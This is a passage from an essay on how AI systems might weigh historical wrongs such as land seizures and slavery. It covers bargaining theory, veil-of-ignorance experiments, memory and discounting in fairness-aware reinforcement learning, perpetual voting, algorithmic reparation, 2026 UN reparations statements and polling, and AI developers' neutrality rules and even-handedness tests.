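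There are good reasons for this filter. Without it, 100 citizens who resent Mara's people could cancel all 30 units if each had a wish, worth 0.3 units, that her people get nothing. The interests of unpopular groups would count for less because other people are hostile to them, and past injustice may have helped create that hostility. People with many friends would get more than their share because their friends wish them well.

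But the filter also removes what the outsiders are trying to express. A citizen who says that her state should keep its promises does not mean that her own life would go better if it did. If the AI counts her view as a preference, the weight it gives the state's duty grows with the number of people who support that duty, and if it filters her view out, the duty has no effect. It would be more accurate to treat her view as a judgement, which may be right or wrong, and look at her reasons.

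An example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggests how this might work. Suppose a company asks people whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The company can reasonably add up the answers if it only wants to know how much people would enjoy the model. But if it is deciding whether to release the model, it might give copyright holders a veto, because they have a claim to the stories that other people lack. A planning system could similarly give Mara's people a veto over building on the burial grounds, however many commuters would like to live there. In both cases, though, someone has to recognise the claim before granting the veto.

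### Bargaining from a stolen position

Bargaining theory combines different people's values by working out what deal they would make, which avoids adding up their satisfaction. That deal depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails.

Suppose two peoples can produce 100 units by cooperating. Without a deal, the first would have 40 and the second 10, so cooperation creates 50 extra units. If they split the extra equally, the first ends up with 65 and the second with 35. The best-known bargaining rule, which John Nash proposed in 1950, picks the deal that maximises the product of the two gains, and it gives the same result here.

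Now suppose both peoples had 25 units until the first took 15 from the second. Without the theft, equal gains would have taken them from (25, 25) to (50, 50). The theft therefore leaves the first people with 15 more units in the final deal and the second with 15 fewer. The bargaining leaves the size of the injustice unchanged, so each party can truthfully say that the negotiations were fair.

David Gauthier tried to exclude such results in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He thought a bargain could be the basis of morality only if nobody brought to it an advantage gained by making the other party worse off. In his example, masters offer to free their slaves in return for willing service. Both sides seem to gain, since the slaves escape the whip and the masters no longer have to pay for overseers. But once the slaves are free, they have no reason to serve, because only the threat of force made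 the deal attractive. Gauthier concludes that rational people will not keep bargains that start from coercion.

His condition would move the two peoples' disagreement point back to (25, 25). Whether the first people would accept that depends on how much there is to share.

| Total from cooperating | Deal from (40, 10) | Deal from (25, 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units | (65, 35) | (50, 50) |
| 60 units | (45, 15) | (30, 30) |

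With 100 units available, the fair deal would give the first people 50, more than the 40 it holds without a deal. It might well agree if the second people refused anything less. With only 60 units, the fair deal would leave it with 30, so it would prefer no deal. If advanced AI makes countries much richer, repair should become easier to negotiate, although growth could not duplicate the burial grounds. The commenter on Arbital's page thinks this kind of growth could end many conflicts between people who just want comfortable lives, but not between people who care about what happens in the world.

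Gauthier's condition is also hard to apply when the people who used force are dead. If Butt is right that each refusal to return the land is a new wrong, the present state still holds an advantage it gained unjustly. If Waldron is right that circumstances have superseded the claim, (40, 10) may have become a fair place to start. We can't use bargaining theory to choose between these views, because the disagreement point has to come from a theory of historical injustice.

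Even a disagreement point that looks impartial can reward people for being dangerous. Bostrom once proposed a bargaining model for people who are unsure which moral theory is right, in which a lottery gives one party complete control if the talks fail. In a note added to Arbital's page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw. If 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, and the others value that hell at −100 and their best outcome at 1, the lottery gives them an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would be better off giving up everything in return for safety. Yudkowsky considers this reason enough not to use the lottery as the disagreement point.

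Starting from people's actual power has a similar effect. The commenter suggests giving each person enough influence that nobody has a reason to oppose the project, so investors and regulators would get more than most people. This might prevent conflict, but groups whose ancestors won their power by conquest would get more influence as a result of that conquest.

### Choosing rules without knowing your place

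The philosopher John Rawls proposed a way to stop people from using such advantages. He imagined them choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position or moral beliefs. Gabriel suggests choosing principles for AI in the same way. He thinks people behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe. They might also want opportunities for human control, oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out, and even insist that AI do the most for the worst off.

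Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested part of this in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), which reports five studies with 2,508 participants. In one version, players belonged to a group that harvested trees, and some had fields with far more trees than others. Each participant chose a rule for an AI assistant, which would either raise the group's total harvest by working mainly in the dense fields or help the players with the sparsest ones. Participants who did not know which field they would have were more likely to choose helping the worst-off. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to stand by it after learning their position, when changing it could have benefited them.

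However, the fields differed by luck, not theft, so the studies did not test whether people behind the veil would choose a rule that repairs past wrongs. To see what that choice might look like, suppose instead that Ada has 40 trees, 15 of which she took from Ben. Ben has 10 left, and Cal has 10 because his soil is poor. The assistant can harvest 20 more trees for the group.

| Rule | Ada | Ben | Cal |
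|---|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Compensate Ben, then help the worst-off | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Make Ada return 15, then help the worst-off | 26.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

Someone who fears ending up at the bottom would avoid the second rule, under which Cal gets only 15. The third rule does best for the worst-off player, but a tax of 15 on whoever has the most trees would produce the same result, even if Ada had acquired her trees honestly. Concern for the worst-off therefore gives the theft no weight of its own, as with Robert and his neighbour, who were equally badly off for different reasons.

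People behind the veil might still choose a rule of repair for its effects, such as deterring theft. They also do not know what they will care about. Any of them might turn out to be like Mara, for whom a treaty or a burial ground matters more than income, so they might want some protection for such things.

They would also have to consider that each of them might turn out to be one of the 40,000 residents who bought their houses in good faith. I suspect they would require prompt return of stolen land, with compensation replacing return once other people had settled there. They would probably want apologies as well, since these demand little of anyone. But they would have chosen these rules by comparing how lives go under different ones, so the reason for the rules would be forward-looking in Wenar's sense, even though officials applying them would have to look back to 1850.

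The result would differ if the choosers might belong to any generation, as Rawls supposed. Someone who could turn out to be a farmer in 1850 would badly want a rule against seizing land and a rule requiring its return in 1851. She would have much less reason to want a payment 150 years later, unless she thought people can benefit after they die.

Gabriel returns to Rawls in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which argues that Rawls's principles apply to AI systems that help decide who gets a loan, welfare payments or parole. Such systems should do as much for the least advantaged as any alternative design would. They should also help to remove the effects of race, class and other circumstances of birth on people's opportunities, which goes further than treating every applicant alike. Gabriel notes that using these systems also raises concerns about historic injustice,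 but he bases his argument on distributive justice.

This would help many descendants of people whom states have wronged. A lender that followed Gabriel's principles might offset a disadvantage Mara inherited, without asking how it began. The lender would do nothing for Owen, the surgeon whose ancestors lost the same land, and it could not tell the state to apologise to either of them.

### Norms instead of preferences

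Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think alignment should not rest on preferences. People form preferences from their values and from reasons, and often revise them, so a list of preferences is at best evidence of what matters to them. Someone would also have to decide how to compare different people's preferences, and that person would have enormous power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead meet standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should help its user without harming others.

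This gives old obligations a more secure place. A treaty can bind a state even if few citizens remember it, so a system that reviews building permits could have to check for treaty claims even if nobody wanted it to. A budgeting system could have to list the state's debts before comparing programmes, much as the constraint adviser does. A system that helps children with algebra would need no rule about obligations from 1850.

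The approach can also allow for payments that leave someone worse off. Equal-gains bargaining can only produce deals that benefit both sides, and a state that pays what it owes may get nothing in return. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people can still reach a fair agreement when mutual benefit is impossible, such as an agreement to compensate someone for harm. They favour standards that developers can justify to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Mara could reasonably reject a rule that cancelled her people's claim merely because most citizens had forgotten it.

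Existing norms may themselves be unjust. If an 1850 law allowed the state to take land, and courts have followed it ever since, a system that obeys current legal norms will treat the seizure as valid. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and people today may be doing the same.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that fair standards need social and political conditions in which people can agree freely. Where no actual agreement exists, they suggest using the norms that people would agree on. This raises Gauthier's question again, because what people would agree on depends on what they bring to the negotiation. If a government invited Mara's people to help write its permit rules, it would have to decide whether to include them as one interest group among many or as the other party to the 1842 treaty.

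## How could past wrongs enter an AI system's objective?

If the government accepts that it owes Mara's people something under the treaty, engineers would still have to turn that debt into a goal an AI system can pursue. The usual way of writing such goals leaves out how the present came about.

Many AI systems learn through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and gradually takes more of those that earn a high reward. At each step, it observes the state of its environment, *s*, and takes an action, *a*, which leads to a new state, *s*′. It then receives a reward given by a formula, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′). Designers usually assume that the environment has the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. If so, the system can maximize its reward without remembering its past.

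Suppose an AI divides water between two villages, Upfield and Lowfield. Its state records only that Upfield's reservoir holds 125 units and Lowfield's holds 75. Upfield may have stolen 25 units from Lowfield, or Lowfield may have given them to Upfield. The state is the same either way, so the same actions earn the same rewards. The AI might send Lowfield more water because Lowfield has less, but it would do so even if nobody had stolen anything.

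The formula could still penalise theft while it happens, since pumping changes the reservoirs' levels in a single step. That might teach the AI to prevent theft. But after that step, nothing in the formula favours returning the water.

### Adding a memory

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) points out that fairness often depends on history. It compares two ways of sending 80,000 vaccine doses to countries A and B over four months. On an even schedule, each country gets 10,000 doses a month. On a lopsided one, A gets 20,000 in each of the first two months and B gets 20,000 in each of the last two. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses, but the lopsided schedule leaves B's people unprotected for longer.

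To capture the difference, they define a status function, *U*, which uses the whole history so far to give each party a number for how well it has done, such as how many doses it has received. Another function combines these numbers into one score, for instance by adding them, multiplying them or taking the lowest. Designers also choose when to apply it. Long-term fairness is the score at the end, when the two schedules tie. Periodic fairness combines scores from regular intervals, such as months, while anytime fairness uses every step. Bounded fairness depends on events, such as the delivery of each million doses.

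Alamdari and colleagues measure unfairness to a party by subtracting the average status from that party's status. On the lopsided schedule, B is 10,000 doses below average after one month, 20,000 below after two, 10,000 below after three, and level after four. These differences add up to −40,000 for B and +40,000 for A, so the history still counts as unfair to B even after the totals match. B would have to be ahead for a while to bring its sum to zero.

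A learning system can act on such a measure if its state includes a memory. The memory, *m*, starts at a value that the designers choose, and a fixed rule updates it after each step:

*m*′ = *μ*(*m*, *a*, *s*′)

The reward can then depend on the memory too. This restores the Markov property, because the relevant part of the past is now part of the present state. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough only for some status functions. The function must have a finite number of possible results, and a simple machine that reads the history one step at a time must be able to work out which result applies. Recording whether a government has apologised would take a single bit. A finite memory cannot track a total that can grow for ever, although a large one is enough for a run of limited length.

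They tested the idea in simulations. In one, a shop bakes a doughnut at each of 100 steps, and the system chooses which of five customers gets it. If that customer is not at the counter, the doughnut goes to waste. The reward favours customers who have had few doughnuts. Their method, FairQCM, keeps a count of each customer's doughnuts and also learns from imagined pasts. For example, after giving a doughnut to a customer who has had three, it can calculate what the reward would have been if she had had seven. FairQCM did better than methods that learned only from real experience, including a neural network that had to learn what information to store.

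In another simulation, a bank lent to two groups with different credit scores and lost reward for any gap in the number of loans each group received. FairQCM again did best, and all the methods met the bank's profit target of 10%.

Nobody in these simulations has wronged anyone. The doughnut shop's memory does not distinguish a customer whom the server snubbed from one who rarely came in, so it supports distributive justice over time. Corrective justice would need a status function that counts only what one party wrongly took from another and has not returned. For Lowfield, the function would count 25 units after a theft and none after a gift. The mathematics allows this, but someone has to specify which transfers were wrongful.

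### Letting the record fade

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, identify a practical problem with a memory that adds up everything. The range of possible totals grows with every step, so the system has more and more situations to learn about. They propose discounting the past:

*Z*ₜ = *γZ*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

Here *Z*ₜ is a party's running total at step *t*, *u*ₜ is what it receives at that step, and *γ* sets how much of the earlier total carries over to the next step, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. If a party can receive at most 1 unit per step and *γ* is 0.9, its total cannot exceed 10. If *γ* were 1, the total could reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps.

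The experiment had ten simulated parties compete for two items at each step. Two of the parties usually benefited more from the items, so a system without memory kept favouring them. Each system trained for a million steps, divided into episodes of 100 to 10,000 steps. Full memory worked well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 its results were as unequal as those of a system without memory. Discounting still worked at that length. A *γ* of 0.9 was enough when the reward depended on the product of everyone's totals, but 0.99 worked better when the reward depended on the lowest total.

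Suppose the record shows one group 50 units ahead of another, and both receive equal amounts from now on. The new amounts cancel out, so the recorded gap is multiplied by *γ* each round. If *γ* is 0.9, the gap is 45 after one round and about 6 after 20. The group that is behind has received no extra units, yet a system that tries to close the recorded gap would then give it only about 6 extra.

| *γ* | Rounds for the gap to halve | Gap after 20 rounds | Gap after 176 rounds |
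|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 6.1 | Almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 40.9 | 8.5 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 49.0 | 41.9 |
| 1 | Never | 50 | 50 |

If each round is a yearly budget, 176 rounds cover the time from 1850 to 2026. Choosing *γ* therefore means choosing how quickly old claims fade. That is a moral choice, but here it is made mainly to make training easier. Waldron argues that claims fade because circumstances change, not because time passes. Most estimates of what slavery cost its victims also add interest.

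The formula also measures time in rounds instead of years. If the government switched from yearly to monthly budgets and left *γ* unchanged, old claims would fade twelve times as fast, even though nobody had chosen this.

Kumar and Yeoh also offer a psychological reason, citing research suggesting that people judge distant events less severely and forgive old wrongs more readily. This research may help predict which allocations people will accept, but it gives weaker support for ignoring a claim, because onlookers can lose interest in a wrong long before its victims do.

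In their best example, Alice receives resources alone for ten steps before Bob arrives. A system with full memory then gives Bob everything until he catches up, which seems unfair to Alice, since she did nothing to keep him away. Discounting shortens Bob's advantage, but it would shorten it just as much if Alice had locked him out. It would make more sense to ignore the steps before Bob arrived if he was merely absent, and to count them in full if Alice excluded him.

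The computational argument may not apply to an old debt. Totals become unmanageable because new amounts keep arriving, but a debt of 50 units from 1850 is one number that stays the same until someone repays part of it. Engineers could discount ordinary allocations and record the debt separately, without a discount.

A blunter way to limit memory is to keep only recent history. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) calculates fairness over a window whose maximum length the designers set in advance. A wrong counts in full until it drops out of the window, then not at all. To save memory, the framework can also discard earlier records once its fairness measure has stayed steady for long enough, so it could delete the evidence of how a stable inequality began.

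*Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), which deals with American law, considers whether historical discrimination should have something like a statute of limitations. It suggests that the legal standard it favours would let developers go back as far as they have good evidence connecting past acts to present disparities. The limit would then depend on surviving records instead of a discount rate. Missing evidence seems a better reason than a discount rate to disregard an old wrong, although this approach penalises people whose records were destroyed.

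### More weight for past losers

Perpetual voting applies a similar idea to groups that make repeated decisions. Under ordinary majority rule, a fixed bloc of 51% can win every time (*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, 2023). If five friends have dinner together every week, and three prefer French food while two prefer Indian, majority rule would choose French every week. In *Perpetual Voting*, Lackner (2020) proposes rules that take earlier results into account, which could let the other two have Indian food some weeks.

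Under one rule, each friend's vote has a weight of 1/(1 + *s*), where *s* is the number of times that friend's choice has won. French food wins the first week by 3 to 2. Each winner's vote then counts for half, so Indian food wins the second week by 2 to 1.5. Over five weeks, the friends eat French food three times and Indian food twice.

This rule has a flaw that resembles discounting. Suppose all five friends want pizza for the two weeks after the first French dinner. The French-food lovers have then had their way three times and the others twice, so the next vote is 0.75 to 0.67 and French food wins again. The minority has lost its turn because of two decisions that nobody disputed. A majority could exploit this by filling the agenda with such decisions. Lackner recommends another rule, Perpetual Consensus, which prevents this and also limits how many times in a row anyone can lose.

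A rule that always sides with whoever has lost most can keep favouring a single aggrieved voter over everybody else, so the others' losses mount up. In *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting*, Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer (2025) prove that with two options and 100 voters, such a rule can leave someone on the losing side in 50 of 100 rounds, even if no two voters ever clash more than once. They obtain better guarantees by raising a voter's weight by a small, fixed percentage after each loss.

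All these rules compensate people for losing, whether or not they were wronged. Under these rules, slaveholders who lost a vote on abolition would have more influence over the next decision. Lackner acknowledges that the case for helping minorities may not hold in high-stakes politics, especially where some people have harmful extremist views.

The rules also don't account for people who weren't allowed to vote. If the law barred Mara's people from voting until last year, they have no recorded losses and start with the same weight as everyone else. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) proposes stand-ins for voters who miss some decisions. Stand-ins could perhaps represent people the law excluded, but somebody would have to decide how those people would have voted.

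### Algorithmic reparation

In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) start from present inequality instead of a tally of past wrongs. They think most work on fair machine learning wrongly assumes that society already rewards merit, so that removing bias from a system is enough. They want systems to direct resources to groups that institutions have long disadvantaged.

Davis and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. It learned from ten years of the company's employment data, and most of those employees were men. Although Amazon had removed applicants' gender, the tool gave lower scores to people who had attended women's colleges. Amazon eventually abandoned it. A reparative version would instead raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and also adjust for race, age and disability. If that proved impossible,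 Davis and colleagues would not use machine learning for hiring at all.

*Algorithmic Reparation* deliberately drops the legal requirement to identify a culprit, a victim and a link between them, because it considers the harms it addresses too diffuse. This makes reparation possible where nobody could prove an individual claim. It also makes reparation harder to distinguish from a forward-looking policy of reducing inequality, though the paper does describe reparative acts as "not just backward looking". And when a higher score wins one applicant a job, a rival loses it, whether or not that rival or the company did anything wrong. Davis and Williams have since developed the proposal into a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*, which argues that repair should replace fairness as the foundation of algorithmic ethics.

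Other researchers use history to decide how a system may use its data. One American healthcare algorithm used patients' past costs to estimate how much care they needed. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this compounding injustice, because the earlier wrong becomes a reason to treat its victims worse. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) contrasts her view with Benjamin Eidelson's, which holds that a severe pattern of unequal opportunity is troubling even without an earlier wrong. Their disagreement resembles the one between backward-looking and forward-looking advisers.

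Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, think Hellman's account condemns too much. Suppose a city spreads cameras evenly across its neighbourhoods and sends police to the crimes in progress that they detect. If segregation helped concentrate crime in certain neighbourhoods, sending police there also adds to the burdens of people who have already suffered injustice. Yet this seems less unfair than using historical crime figures to decide where to patrol.

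Their explanation is that the footage would still be good evidence in a world without segregation, while the crime figures would probably no longer predict much. When evidence fails this test, they recommend more caution in using it to punish people, and see an extra reason to use it to help them. The crime figures might justify better street lighting, for instance. If poor patients benefit less from a drug because they struggle to attend appointments, a hospital should arrange transport instead of refusing them the drug.

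A lender could apply the test to Mara. If people from her district often miss repayments because the seizure left their families without savings, her district is a poor reason to reject her but a good reason to offer her support. The test doesn't establish that anyone owes her anything, but it requires less guesswork than working out what her people would own today, since the lender only has to judge whether one correlation would have held without the seizure.

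It is unclear whether people would accept such systems. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,193 people in the United States about algorithms for hiring and bail. Participants generally liked an algorithm that ignored demographic groups and disliked one that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about one that favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the neutral algorithm, while conservatives thought it as unfair as the one favouring the privileged. For bail, the main division was between white participants and others. Telling participants about past and continuing discrimination made no measurable difference, perhaps because they already disagreed about which groups were marginalised.

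Repair can also concern how people build a system. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* follows Tattle, an Indian organisation that creates safety datasets with people who have experienced or responded to online abuse. For one project, 23 contributors helped write 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing language models. Tattle found it hard to decide how to reward contributors fairly and how much control they should have over the data.

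### Who makes the first entry?

Except for algorithmic reparation and the test for evidence, these methods normally account only for events after the system starts running. A water-sharing AI that starts the day after Upfield's theft has no record of it. If the AI then treats the villages equally, its record will show a fair history.

Alamdari and colleagues' framework allows for an earlier wrong because designers choose the memory's starting value. They could record a debt of 50 units to Mara's people. A system that divides a yearly budget might then pay them 10 extra units a year for five years, reduce the recorded debt each time, and return to equal shares. Unlike a permanent extra weight on their preferences, the extra payments stop once the government has paid in full. If the recorded debt also faded by a tenth each year, the payments would end in the fourth year, after a total of only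 about 38 units.

Someone still has to choose the 50. Butt might add something for every petition the government has refused, while Wenar might add nothing for people born after the seizure. Engineers who leave the memory blank have also made a choice, though it may look like a default setting. An official who sees only the yearly allocations could not tell whether anyone had considered the question.

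Even a complete record does not ensure repair. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,060 reported incidents in which AI systems themselves had caused harm or controversy. Someone took steps to acknowledge the harm in 54% of the incidents, but only 15% led to any remedy and 6% to compensation. The figures come from public reports, so they may leave out private settlements.

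General-purpose assistants usually have no explicit ledger of past wrongs. When another model's scores serve as the reward, as in Kundu and colleagues' experiment, those scores can reflect the seizure of 1850 only if the user's question mentions it or the scoring model has learned about it from its own training data. If the seizure appears in that data mostly as a "cession", the scoring model may give a low score to an answer that treats it as theft, even though nobody at the company decided what the government owes.

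## What should an AI say when people disagree about what is owed?

The government, its voters and Mara's people could all ask the same assistant what the state owes for 1850, and each might hope for a different answer. Real governments and publics are just as divided, for example over reparations for the transatlantic slave trade, which United Nations bodies took up twice in 2026.

### Two UN statements and a refusal to pay

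In March 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution that called the trafficking of enslaved Africans "the gravest crime against humanity" and asked for reparations. It passed by 123 votes to 3, with 52 abstentions. Lederer (2026), in *It's time for slavery reparations, 'the gravest crime against humanity'*, reports that Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against it, while the United Kingdom and all 27 members of the European Union abstained. The American delegate denied any legal right to reparations for wrongs that were "not illegal under international law at the time they occurred".

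In August the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, a group of experts that monitors a 1965 treaty against racial discrimination, went further. Its *General recommendation No. 40 on reparatory justice* says that states in the treaty "must implement" reparatory measures for people of African descent, including monetary ones. News reports differed on how strong this duty is. JURIST's *UN Committee holds states have legal duty to consider transatlantic slave trade* (2026) describes a duty to consider reparations, while *The prickly issue of financial compensation for slavery* (2026), from the news agency AFP, describes a duty to compensate. The committee's wording is closer to AFP's description, although it names no sums. The treaty is binding, but the committee's reading of it is guidance that a government can dispute.

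Former slave-trading states rely on a rule called intertemporality, under which an act is wrongful only if it broke an obligation the state had at the time. A UN committee thinks slavery was already unlawful under several legal frameworks before treaties banned it in the nineteenth century, and it cites a maxim from African legal thought that "a crime does not rot". But its main argument does not depend on the trade having been unlawful in 1700. The committee concedes that the lasting effects of a finished act do not, by themselves, amount to a continuing breach. It argues instead that states have a duty today to eliminate racial discrimination, which includes repairing slavery's consequences where they take the form of present discrimination. According to CP24's *UN committee says countries must consider reparations for slave trade* (2026), the committee calls its approach a "paradigm shift".

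This argument is close to Lu's and Nuti's view that an old injustice matters most while it persists. It would do little for a prosperous descendant who faced no discrimination. But elsewhere in the document, the committee wants reparations to recognise what slavery did to the dignity of the enslaved. It also treats the denial of reparatory justice as a distinct form of discrimination, much as Butt treats each refusal to pay as a new wrong.

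Britain set out its objections in 2022, which Saito (2026) summarises in *Reparations And Decolonization* from an article by the legal scholar E. Tendayi Achiume. Britain argued that the slave trade was lawful at the time and that reparations would divert resources from tackling racism and inequality today. It also objected that the declaration of a 2001 UN conference on racism, which reparations campaigners often cite, was itself racist. The future-only adviser makes the same argument about resources in favour of the health programme. On lawfulness, Achiume replies that colonialism and international law shaped each other, so nobody should expect the colonisers' law to redress harms it made possible.

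In November 2026 Britain agreed with other Commonwealth countries to hold a "time-bound inclusive and good-faith dialogue" about the harms of the slave trade. New Vision's *UK to hold talks on harms of slave trade* (2026) reports that Britain ruled out financial reparations and had not yet set a timetable. Euronews' *Slavery reparations 'not feasible' for UK, foreign minister says* (2026) reports that the foreign secretary called reparations "not feasible". Whether Britain can afford or arrange reparations doesn't settle whether it owes them, since a debtor who cannot pay may still owe the money.

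Other states have gone further on symbolic measures than on payment. The Netherlands apologised and created a €200 million fund for education, research and commemoration. In 2023, France's Court of Cassation rejected a claim by plaintiffs from Martinique, partly because the time limit had passed.

### What the public thinks

YouGov's *Juneteenth and Slavery* (2026) surveyed 1,109 American adult citizens in June. Most opposed cash payments, but Black respondents strongly supported them.

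| Should the US government... | All adults | Black adults | White adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologise to Black Americans for slavery? | 44% yes, 37% no | 79% yes, 5% no | 35% yes, 47% no |
| Pay descendants of enslaved people? | 28% yes, 52% no | 72% yes, 5% no | 18% yes, 63% no |
| Pay all Black Americans? | 21% yes, 55% no | 63% yes, 3% no | 13% yes, 67% no |

Only 133 of the respondents were Black, so their figures are less precise, but the gap is far too large to be sampling error. Britain is similarly divided. In March 2026, YouGov's *Most of the public are opposed* found that 60% of British adults opposed paying reparations to countries affected by the trade and 24% supported it. Among Black adults, 71% supported it.

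The wording of the question also matters. In a 2025 YouGov poll that Henderson describes in *Poll*, 38% of Americans thought Black Americans should receive reparations and 43% disagreed, a much narrower gap than on cash payments. In the same poll, 56% supported reparations for Native Americans. Verasight's *Ending racist policies is the most popular reparations proposal* (2025) gave 1,000 Americans a list of measures. Of these respondents, 49% chose stopping current racist policies, 28% an apology and 18% a cash transfer, while 31% wanted no reparations. An assistant can therefore give quite different but accurate impressions of "what Americans think" about reparations, depending on which question it cites.

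Polls also mix moral views with forecasts. In the June survey, 48% expected payments to descendants to increase racial divisions and 9% expected them to reduce divisions. Some opponents of payment might change their minds if they learned that it would not increase divisions. Others would still deny that the government owes anything.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on opposite sides of deep disagreements. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state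 it plainly, even if some people dislike the answer. Businesses that build products on Claude can adjust the default, so a debating tool might have it argue only one side.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, takes a similar approach. Under the 2025 versions, models should describe the significant views on a contested moral question without taking a stance, and make the strongest case for each when a user asks. But they should be clear that grave human rights violations, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

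Under either set of rules, an assistant could tell the government that soldiers drove families off land that a treaty had reserved for them. It could presumably add that this was wrong. It would describe several views on whether the state should now pay the families' descendants.

Word choice makes the boundary less clear than it looks. "Ceded" implies consent, and "stolen" implies that the families were the rightful owners. "Transferred" sounds neutral, but it leaves out the soldiers. An assistant might do better to describe what happened, including the burning houses, than to look for one word that both sides accept.

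In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truthful, including about history, and to be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless a user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

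The order's opening section lists systemic racism and intersectionality among the ideas to keep out of models. The UN committee uses both ideas to explain what states must do. A model that adopted the committee's terms as its own would fail the order's neutrality test, but the committee would see avoiding them on principle as partisan. A model could still attribute the terms to the committee and explain why the US government objects to them.

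### Testing for even-handedness

Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposing political sides, such as an essay defending a policy and an essay attacking it. Anthropic then used a model to grade whether both answers were equally thorough, engaged and well argued.

| Model | Pairs judged even-handed |
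|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The differences at the top are small, and the main grader was one of Anthropic's own models. A month earlier, OpenAI had published a different test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI used it to check for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that emotionally charged prompts were the most likely to produce bias.

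All these models are more than a year old, and an overall score does not show how a model handles reparations. A score for even-handedness also measures whether two answers match in quality, not whether either is right. A model could write equally good essays for and against paying Mara's people while assuming in both that her ancestors sold the land.

In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) argues that every accusation of bias depends on a standard of justice. People may judge a distribution by equal treatment, need, merit, expected welfare or historical repair, and what looks fair by one standard can look biased by another. He also warns against treating a model's liberal, inclusive tone as neutral, since that tone may come from the model's training texts, human raters or safety training.

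Neuman compares how people, models without fine-tuning and finished assistants judge classic moral dilemmas. He varies who the people in each dilemma are and whether the judge knows their own place in it. He hypothesizes that a language model might achieve a kind of impartiality by combining many human standpoints, a "view from everywhere", whereas Rawls asked people to forget who they were. He acknowledges that a model could instead be averaging the opinions in its training data or repeating language that its developers rewarded.

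One test he suggests is whether a model's judgement stays the same when the groups' names change but their material circumstances do not. This is a good way to detect prejudice, but a backward-looking adviser could fail it without being prejudiced. Suppose a model supports a payment to Mara's people and opposes the same payment to an equally poor group of settlers' descendants. If the prompt gives only present incomes, exchanging the names also exchanges the histories the model associates with them, including whose land the state took. A fairer test would state the history in the prompt, exchange it along with the names, and check that the model supports paying whichever group lost its land.

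### One verdict from several theories

Suppose the government has to spend the fund and asks the AI for a recommendation rather than a survey of opinion. If the AI is unsure which moral view is right, it could multiply each view's score for an option by its credence in that view, meaning how probable it thinks the view is, and add the results. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a method of this kind in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

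Say the AI has 60% credence in the future-only view and 40% in the view that the claim has a weight of its own, *w*. The health programme scores 120 on both. The payment scores 100 on the first and 100 + *w* on the second, so its expected score is:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (100 + *w*) = 100 + 0.4*w*

The payment wins only if *w* is more than 50. The weight of 30 that persuaded the convinced weighing adviser is no longer enough.

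| Credence that the claim has its own weight | Weight needed for the payment to win |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 20 |
| 80% | More than 25 |
| 40% | More than 50 |
| 10% | More than 200 |

The method's great strength is that it accounts for the possibility of a serious mistake. An adviser who followed only the more likely view would ignore the claim, however large it was. Goodin and Barry reason similarly about the Harvard bribe.

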